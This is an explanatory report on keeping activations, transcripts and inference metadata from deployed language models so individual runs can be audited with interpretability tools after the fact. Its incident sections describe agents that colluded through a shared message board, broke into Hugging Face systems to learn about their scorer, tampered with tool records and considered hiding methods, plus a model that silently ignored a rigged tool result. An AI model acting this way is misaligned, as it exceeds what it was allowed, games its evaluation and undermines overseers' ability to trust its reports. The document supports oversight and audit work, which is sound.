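# Keeping activations and inference metadata from deployed AI systems for later interpretability audits

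## What does a language model compute during a request, and what is normally kept?

A large language model is a program that continues text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called vectors. For every word it produces, it computes far more numbers than it outputs. An activation is the intermediate vector that the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent.

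Companies that run language models for the public usually log some of the input and output text but discard the activations almost at once. This matters mainly when someone wants to investigate a run afterwards. Suppose a model working as an agent reports that a test passed when it failed, and the text doesn't show whether the model internally represented the failure. To examine the model's internal computation, an investigator needs the activations or enough of a record to recompute them. Such a record includes the transcript (the text of the run, with any tool calls and their results) and inference metadata (details of how the model was run, such as the model version, sampling settings and software build).

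### One request, step by step

When a user sends the prompt "My favourite colour is" to a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, a serving program receives it first. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* walks through the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The program gives the request an ID, records its arrival time, and converts the text into token numbers. This example assumes one token per word, so the prompt becomes four tokens.

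The model looks up a vector for each token, several thousand numbers long, in a table that forms part of its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training). This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. A layer, as *DUAL-BLADE* (2026) lays out the standard design, has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also known as an MLP. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the residual vector h of each token:

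h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The MLP processes each token separately, and attention passes information between tokens. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector. For token i, it multiplies qᵢ by the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i, then scales these products and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to add up the values vⱼ. Later tokens are excluded, so the vectors for "favourite" cannot depend on "colour".

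After layer 80 the program takes the residual vector at the last position, "is", and multiplies it by a large matrix. The result is the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities from the logits z, the program divides them by a setting called the temperature, T, and normalises:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the only candidate tokens are "blue", "green" and "red", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature T = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The program then picks a token at random. In the simplest scheme, it generates a number between 0 and 1, which a seed fixes in advance, and checks where that number falls in the cumulative probabilities. A draw of 0.70 gives "green" at T = 1 and "blue" at T = 0.5, so identical activations can lead to different text. The draw also affects everything computed afterwards,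 because the chosen token becomes the next input. A transcript records the chosen token but not how likely the alternatives were.

### Prefill and decode

The model processes the four prompt tokens together in a single pass, called prefill. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one drawn before it. In this decode phase, the program feeds "green" through all 80 layers, draws the next token, feeds that one through, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

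Attention for "green" needs the keys and values of the four earlier tokens. The program has kept these in the KV cache so as not to compute them again. Every decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry per layer. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), D the numbers per head, S the tokens held and b the bytes per number. The leading 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. For the Llama model, with 8 heads of 128 numbers at two bytes each, this comes to 320 KiB a token, and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

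Suppose the model adds a full stop after "green" and then samples the end marker. The finished exchange is 29 bytes of text. The model processed six tokens to produce it, and their keys and values total 983,040 numbers, not counting the residual stream.

The end marker is not among the six. As *SparseEngine* (2026) points out, the last token drawn has no keys or values until a further pass processes it, and here no further pass takes place. An auditor who reruns the full text will therefore get activations for the last token that the original run may never have computed. A run can also compute activations for tokens that are missing from the transcript. In speculative decoding, which Gordic describes as a way to save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, computing activations even for those it rejects.

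Servers also handle many users at once. vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one long sequence and uses masks so that each token attends only to tokens from its own request. The mix of requests in a forward pass depends on the traffic at that moment, which is one reason a later recomputation may give values that differ in the last digits.

### What disappears, and what an operator logs

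Activations are normally lost because GPU memory is limited. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that serving systems budget this memory tightly for the KV cache and large batches, and reuse the rest aggressively. Later results soon overwrite each layer's output. To save that output, the system has to copy it first, in the middle of a computation that engineers have tuned to run with as few interruptions as possible. The logits last until the system samples the next token. Attention weights are even harder to save, because fast attention code computes them in small pieces and never writes out the full table. Yu and colleagues list them as inaccessible unless someone modifies that code.

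The KV cache lasts longer. When a request ends, vLLM returns the cache's blocks to a free pool, but their contents remain until another request needs the space, and vLLM can reuse them for a new prompt that begins with the same tokens. Li and colleagues see a wider shift among servers, from freeing the cache at the end of each request to moving it between machines and keeping it for later use.

Commercial services sell this reuse as prompt caching. According to OpenAI's late-2026 developer guide, the cache holds key and value tensors, not the tokens themselves. For older models, entries in memory typically last 5 to 10 minutes without use, and an hour at most. From GPT-5.6 onwards, customers get a minimum of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. When the tensors go to storage attached to the GPU machines, OpenAI encrypts them and keeps them for at most 24 hours. For OpenAI models on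 its Azure cloud, Microsoft keeps in-memory entries for up to an hour after last use, and extended retention raises the limit to a day.

So for some requests, the provider keeps part of the model's internal state for up to a day after the run. This cache is awkward for an auditor to use because the provider built it for speed, it covers prefixes of prompts that someone may send again, and it contains keys and values, while most interpretability tools take the residual stream.

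Logs mostly contain text and bookkeeping data. By default, OpenAI logs use of its developer service to monitor for abuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, unless it must keep them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs.

Developers who call a model from their own software often keep a second log. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records. Its draft *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, recommends recording the name of the model that answered, the temperature and related settings, the token counts and the reason generation stopped. The seed is included only if the request contained one. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to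 contain personal data. The list has no field for activations or for the numerical precision of the computation. OpenTelemetry has since moved these fields to a separate repository, where the list may have changed.

The serving software also monitors things like GPU use, memory and errors. A developer who follows the draft's defaults may therefore record the temperature setting and exactly how many tokens a model produced, but none of the text it wrote.

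### Tools for reading an activation

If an activation does survive, an auditor has several instruments to apply to it.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts one property from an activation. A linear probe computes w·h + b for an activation vector h, and researchers fit w and b on activations from examples where they already know the answer. Probes take little compute to run. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes identified high-stakes conversations using far less compute than a monitor that is itself a language model.

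A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can name. Researchers must train one for each model and layer they want to read. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the first attempt used activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens of text.

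A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built theirs at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy turns the activation into a description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result closely matches the original. The descriptions can be wrong in their details, so how far to trust them is a separate question.

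In an intervention, researchers change an activation in a running model and observe what happens to the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The Anthropic team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the words around it, converted the edit into a vector and added that to the residual stream at that one token. The edit worked about half the time, typically producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". This kind of test always uses a new run, so it requires a working copy of the model, not just a stored vector.

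### Auditing a run that is over

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their method on Opus 4.6 before its release. Such an audit examines what the model tends to do, how often, and why. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The team examined five such transcripts and found that the method's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it. In the Russian case, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt and still got Russian. They traced the habit to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The auditors could rerun the model whenever they liked and could use any transcript that showed the behaviour.

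An interpretability audit after the fact examines one run that has already ended. Another of Anthropic's pre-release cases is an example of what an auditor might investigate. The team gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions contained references to deception and to something incorrect at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens leading up to it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

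A paying customer might encounter the same problem, act on the number, and later want to know what happened. The reading depends on a handful of tokens in one transcript. An investigator could run the prompt a hundred more times to learn how often the model ignores the tool, which is useful but is evidence about the model's general behavior. Each new run has its own random draws, and if the model was working as an agent, the files and websites it used may have changed since. To say anything about the customer's run, the investigator needs the activations from that run.

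An operator can copy activations out while the model is running and store them, or keep the exact tokens and the weights so that someone can run the tokens through the model again later. The second method, called replay, needs no decode phase because the whole text already exists and can be processed as prefill. Goodfire collected the activations for its sparse autoencoder this way, from existing text. Copying uses storage and slows the server a little on every run it covers, including the great majority that nobody will ever ask about. Replay uses few resources until someone requests the activations, but it recomputes them, so they may have small numerical differences from the originals. It is also impossible once the weights or any part of the input is gone.

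## What records did investigators of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident have, and what was missing?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them wanted information about the automatic scorer that would grade their work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own models were involved. Most of the runs had ended by then, so investigators had to rely on the records OpenAI had kept to learn why the agents had acted as they did.

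METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence investigators had and what was missing. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information before publication. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

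### The transcripts and the message board

The investigators had two collections of records. The first held about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each transcript covered a single agent's run and included its actions and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works). The second was a copy of the message board. It had 1.2 million entries but only somewhat over 70,000 distinct messages and files, because agents had split long files across hundreds or thousands of entries.

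With both collections, the team could trace a message to the point in a transcript where an agent wrote it and to the points where other agents read it. They could also use this tracing to check whether transcripts were missing.

The check mattered because the first sets of transcripts were far from complete. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then some 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the author of only three in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then ran a larger test and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

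For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple text search to find every ExploitGym run that had touched the main board during the period. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells to the public. METR was able to correct some mistakes using this wider set. For example, it had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it was an agent's name. Nobody can work out what share of the agents took part from a set of transcripts picked for signs of intrusion, because it leaves out most of the agents that didn't.

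### Missing stretches and missing times

When METR repeated its test on the larger collection, it traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent, or to a script an agent had written, without finding the action, and could not link the last one to either. Some of the six dated from after the agent's transcript broke off. Two came from a stretch that disappeared when the agent's container, the closed-off computing environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. A reset also rolled back the agent's memory, and the agent that wrote those two messages later reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

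METR estimates from this that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity between July 7 and July 13, and that resets alone accounted for a loss of 3 to 4%. These losses are small for most questions about the incident, but a missing stretch of transcript is a serious problem for an auditor studying a particular decision, because it also makes a replay impossible.

Agents had also used an earlier board before OpenAI rebuilt the package store on July 6. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild had erased that board's messages, and METR saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI's technical report says staff preserved the old system's storage when they took the system offline, so some of the messages may still exist.

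The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the time and computing power available. The order of events is usually clear within one transcript but not across a thousand, so it is hard to tell whether an agent came up with an idea itself or read it on the board first.

METR's solution was to look for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance because it had run a command that prints the date. For an action between two such moments, the team assumed that each step in the transcript took equally long:

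t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here n is the action's position in the transcript, and n₁ and n₂ are the positions where the agent saw the times t₁ and t₂. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, an action at step 210 gets the time 14:02:30.

To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls. Compared with these, the times that agents had seen were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates between them were accurate to within a few minutes.

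METR mostly made up for the missing times, but it took a lot of work to recover what an ordinary log would have contained. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every important coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but it doesn't know, because it has no record of why each run ended.

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls whose record did not match what ran, so those transcripts are not a reliable record of what the computer did. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones. According to METR, the agents did not see any output that the transcripts leave out. If that is right, even these transcripts accurately record what the model read and wrote, and a replay would still start from the correct input.

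This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which states that none of the tampering with tool records it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may mean only that its logs correctly captured what passed between the model and its tools. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither organisation explains the discrepancy. A later section covers how an operator can protect logs against this kind of tampering.

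### The model was locked away

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which METR could not query. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use the model either.

This ruled out two kinds of work. First, the investigators could not run new experiments on the model that had done most of the damage. One agent, for example, reasoned that an attack on outside systems went beyond its task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should carry on. With access to the model, an investigator could delete the peers' messages from that agent's context, sample the next step a hundred times, and count how often it still carried on. Without the model, the agent's own explanation is the main evidence that its peers influenced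 its decision.

The team also could not replay the transcripts to recover activations, so it could not use any tool that reads activations. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents, and used it to read and classify transcripts. But findings about Sol would not automatically apply to a model with different training.

The lockdown explains only some of what METR left out. The terms METR had agreed with OpenAI already excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also doesn't report asking for activations.

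OpenAI reports that it moved the affected family of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and started to "rekey" the checkpoints. Rekeying replaces the encryption keys without changing the weights, so OpenAI could still authorise a replay of these runs as long as it keeps the right checkpoint, a working key and the exact tokens. OpenAI doesn't say in its report how long it will keep the weights.

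After a model breaks into another company, its operator could keep it out of general research use and still permit replays on an isolated machine. A replay is much less dangerous than a new run because the model needs no tools or internet connection, and nobody has to act on the tokens it predicts.

### No mention of activations

Neither METR nor OpenAI mentions activations, probe outputs or any interpretability method in its report. METR's evidence about the agents' reasoning is text. OpenAI's own retrospective reviews also examined text, covering chains of thought, actions and final outputs across millions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI may have saved or studied some activations without saying so publicly.

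The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Because Sol had taken part in the incident, METR could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading the team, although they noticed no case of this.

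### What the transcripts established anyway

Even so, METR identified the models involved, reconstructed the course of the attack over several days, and traced most messages to their authors. It also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The transcripts also explained why the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer when they could have submitted correct answers and passed. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents' reasoning would be very hard to work out from a list of commands alone.

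METR had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several reasons). METR did not have time to check these labels closely. The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger, because METR can quote them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

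OpenAI's data support the view that impossible tasks caused much of this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it's plausible given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. Reading the available text sooner would probably have helped detect this attack more than storing activations.

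The text is weaker evidence of what an agent meant. One agent considered holding back a method from the board "to avoid swarm and service patch", and METR couldn't tell whether it was worried about people noticing or only about a software fix. METR also marked other parts of the agents' clipped reasoning as unclear. Its finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans shows only that they rarely wrote about it.

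On July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April. Tarre's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and that the three incidents involved only six of them. Commands and their results are usually enough to tell whether a model reached the internet, so Anthropic could check this months later, but only because it had kept the transcripts. Under a 30-day limit, like OpenAI's default for customer logs, the April transcripts would have been deleted before the review began.

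## Can the activations be recomputed later from the transcript?

An operator can usually recompute activations later if it has kept the exact tokens and weights. These determine the activations, apart from rounding errors and any changes the operator makes to the model while it runs. The readable text of a conversation often isn't enough, because it leaves out some of what the model processed.

### How a replay works

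An auditor replays the earlier exchange ("My favourite colour is green.") by loading the same weights and feeding in all six token numbers as a single prefill. A hook, which is a few added lines of code, copies the residual stream at the layers the auditor chooses.

Although "green" is now part of the input from the start, the masks stop "is" from using it, so each position gets the same vector it had during generation. The pass is also quick. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking the work of companies that run models for others.

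The masks also limit the damage from a gap in the record. If tokens are missing at step 300 of an agent's run, the replay is still good up to that step, but the vectors after it are unreliable because the originals may have depended on the missing tokens.

### What the seed is for

A replay doesn't need the seed. The seed helped decide which token came next, and the record already contains that token.

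The seed matters if the auditor wants to check why the run contains "green" and not "blue". According to Karvonen and colleagues, vLLM and most other modern engines draw tokens with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. The program uses the seed to generate a random number gᵢ for every candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to the logit zᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

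token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

Suppose "blue", "green" and "red" have logits 2, 1 and 0, as before, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4. At T = 1 the totals are 2.2, 2.5 and −0.4, so the program picks "green". At T = 0.5 they are 2.1, 1.75 and −0.2, so it picks "blue". An auditor who has the seed can generate the same random numbers, multiply them by T, add them to the replayed logits and check whether the recorded token has the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues did this and found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method can also show whether a company ran the model it claimed, which a later section covers.

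The seed also helps an auditor test how a different prompt would have changed the answer. If the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt and generates a new answer with the original random numbers, any change comes from the deletion, apart from rounding. With new random numbers, the answer might also change by chance. To find out how likely other answers were in general, the auditor needs many different seeds, and the original is no more useful than any other.

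A recorded seed helps only if the program always turns it into the same random numbers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that PyTorch's standard sampling function does not do this when it handles several requests together. SGLang, another open-source serving program, replaced it with a function that computes the noise for each request from that request's seed.

### Why the numbers come out slightly different

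A replay rarely gives exactly the original numbers. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions can change the total. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab give an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Ordinary numbers have the same problem in bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves the total at 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 at the end, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

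Each number in an activation comes from sums over thousands of products. The GPU programs that compute these sums, called kernels, often split them into pieces, sum the pieces in parallel and add the results. The split depends on the size of the whole batch, so a kernel may add the numbers for a request in a different order when the request shares the GPU with ten others than when it runs alone.

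Repeated runs of the same input vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. People often blamed parallel threads finishing in random order. That causes variation only if a kernel uses atomic adds, in which threads add to a shared total as they finish, and a typical forward pass usually contains none, according to an article quoted by Willison (2025). Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment on this variation in which 1,000 runs of one input through Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs. The runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so random draws played no part.

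In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of this variation is random. Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format, the way the model was split across GPUs and the batch size. Repeated runs then agreed to the last bit, except for some models with weights compressed to integers, whose kernels did use atomic adds. These included Kimi K2 Thinking, the model for which Goodfire trained its sparse autoencoder.

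A replay runs the computation differently even on the same GPU with the same software. The original run generated its answer one token at a time, in batches with other people's requests, while the replay processes the whole transcript in one pass. To match the original bit for bit, the auditor would have to feed in the recorded tokens step by step, in batches of the original sizes.

Rounding can have larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. These models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can swap them, so that different weights process the token. Karvonen and colleagues add that some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take, so a token's route can depend on what other users have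 sent. But in Cankaya's tests, the content of neighbouring requests never affected the results, and three mixture-of-experts models gave identical probabilities on repeated runs. Whether other requests matter probably depends on the serving software.

Copying activations can also change them. Yu and colleagues ran a small Qwen model in bf16 with hooks in different places. Hooks on the residual stream, the MLP or the logits left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries or keys changed it slightly, because they made the software round and write out an intermediate result that it would normally have passed straight to the next step. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the hooks changed the output.

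### How much the drift matters

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bf16, changing only the batch size moved the activation vector at the end of the prompt by roughly 1% of the vector's length. The drift hardly grew from layer to layer and had no consistent direction. It was about eight times smaller in fp16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision.

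The table sets these results beside Cankaya's. Percentages give the length of the difference as a share of the length of the original vector.

| What changed between two runs | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | none | Cankaya |
| Layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | none | Cankaya |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, 12.8 to 12.9 | none | Cankaya |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, 11.8 to 12.1 | 1–5% | Cankaya |
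| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.13–0.17% | Khatri |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.5–1.3% | Khatri |
| 32-bit arithmetic to bf16, for Gemma-3-4B | 0.44% | Khatri |

Cankaya ranks number format as the largest source of drift and batch size among the smallest. Khatri's Gemma result doesn't fit that ranking well, because changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more (0.49%) than switching from 32-bit arithmetic to bf16. But Khatri's result comes from one model and the margin is narrow, and Cankaya's rough ranking also covers heavily compressed weights.

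To see whether drift of this size affects an audit, Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, and compared each probe's classifications of the same examples in two runs. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed between runs, and at the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of that increase came from runs in which the text had diverged. Where it had diverged, 12.9% of classifications changed, against 0.15% where the tokens matched. In bf16, changing the batch size led to a different first token for 2.1% of inputs, and at token 20 the two runs had different tokens for 25%.

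This is the main reason to replay the recorded tokens instead of asking the model to generate its answer again. A replay can't produce different text, so the figure for matching tokens is the relevant one. That figure is only an approximation, because Khatri compared generation runs with each other, not with a later prefill.

Real audits may also be harder than detecting spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they have to work at low false-alarm rates on cases that are harder to tell apart. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a study of probes that try to predict unsafe tool calls by agents, shows a small sign of this. On a different type of accelerator, its results for a set of 60 cases changed by two borderline cases. Khatri's batches of 4 to 16 requests were also small for a busy server.

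An auditor with a single disputed run can measure the drift by replaying the run at several batch sizes. Khatri found that the activations at batch size 16 were about as far from those at 4 as from those at 8, as if each size added its own random rounding noise. If that holds for the model in question, the original run should differ from the replays about as much as they differ from each other, and a probe score that stays well above the threshold in every replay was probably above it originally. If the score is above the threshold in some replays and below it in others, the replays can't show which side the original score was on.

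An auditor could also replay the transcript in 32-bit arithmetic. Khatri's Gemma result suggests that this comes about as close to a bf16 original as a second bf16 run would. Two auditors who replay this way should also get almost the same numbers as each other. When Khatri changed only the batch size in 32-bit arithmetic, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

### Making a run repeat exactly

An operator can also prevent the drift by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines published a set of these batch-invariant kernels with its article. They replace the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, as listed in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with the kernels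 gave identical output with an overhead of about 61.5%, and that the SGLang team later cut the overhead to about 34%.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always split sums in the fastest way. In one matrix multiplication that Gond and colleagues timed, the standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant one 194 trillion. Better kernels may close much of this gap. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's claim that the batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models add very little overhead.

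LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids most of this overhead by checking tokens after generating them. It generates a group of tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch the server has put together, but doesn't release them yet. It then feeds the group through the model again in a pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the second pass produces the same tokens, LLM-42 sends them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the KV cache with the keys and values from the second pass, because two runs can produce the same tokens and still leave slightly different numbers in the cache.

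Tokens rarely differ, so this takes fairly little extra computation. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the requests needed no correction. In the worst of eight workloads, with every request in the repeatable mode, LLM-42 recomputed 11% of the tokens. Operators can turn the mode on for only selected requests. With 11 requests running and one of them in repeatable mode, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. SGLang produced 931 in its ordinary mode and 415 in its deterministic mode, which slows every request in the batch.

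Gond and colleagues tested whether the tokens repeat but did not look at activations. The final cache, however, comes from passes of a fixed size, so an auditor with the same type of GPU, the same software and the same grouping of tokens should be able to recompute it exactly. LLM-42 can't yet reuse cached prompts or work with speculative decoding, and many commercial services would be reluctant to give up those features.

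An auditor may not have the same type of GPU, especially years later. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, wrote matrix-multiplication kernels that fix the order of additions. The kernels also avoid the GPU's tensor cores, which are fast units whose rounding differs between generations. They gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases. An earlier method, LayerCast, also computes in 32 bits but uses Nvidia's own kernels, and it didn't give identical results on all three GPUs in any of the seven cases. The new kernels don't cover attention or normalisation, which could still vary.

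These methods help only if the operator used them in the original run, but Cankaya's approach works with ordinary serving software. It imitates the GPU's rounding step by step on a CPU. It reproduced the intermediate results of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for four types of Nvidia GPU. All 71 million numbers in the attention part of a layer matched the GPU's over 4,000 tokens. To use this approach, the auditor has to know exactly how the original computation ran.

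### Recording what the model processed

Wrong execution settings cause the kind of drift described above. Replaying with the wrong tokens or weights runs a different computation, and the resulting activations may still look normal.

The operator should keep the token numbers, because they can't always be recovered from readable text. A model might write "green" as "gre" followed by "en", but converting the finished word back into tokens would produce a single token. The replay would then have one fewer position and different vectors from that point on. Displayed text also often omits the special tokens that separate the user's message from the model's answer and from tool results.

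A customer's copy of a conversation won't include the system prompt, the instructions that operators usually put before the user's message. The template that assembles the prompt can add more text. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs. The change of date caused all of these differences, but they looked exactly like a hardware effect. An auditor who rebuilds a prompt a year later could also insert the wrong date.

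Sinha deals with this problem by labelling every activation with the source of its prompt. The label "exact_prefix" means the activation comes from the exact input the model had at that point, and "normalized_replay" means someone rebuilt the prompt from saved fields such as the task and the tool results. Sinha treats exact-prefix activations as the stronger evidence. Each record also includes a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if the prompt does.

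In one test, a probe worked almost as well on rebuilt prompts as on exact prefixes. Sinha took 200 records of agents at work, 160 of which contained an attacker's instructions hidden in material such as emails, and used the probe to tell the attacked cases from the clean ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one, was 1.000 with exact prefixes and 0.999 with rebuilt prompts. But this test is easy because the attacker's text appears in only one group of prompts, and a few rebuilding mistakes wouldn't hide that difference. In the case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool result, the reading depended on a few tokens, so a small mistake in the prompt could matter much more.

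Rebuilt prompts can also contain information that the originals lacked. Some of Sinha's early prompts included the tool call that the agent was about to propose, and whether the case was an attack. This inflated the results until the error was found in the records of how each prompt was built. An auditor working backwards from a known incident could easily make the same mistake, for example by including a log entry that the agent never received.

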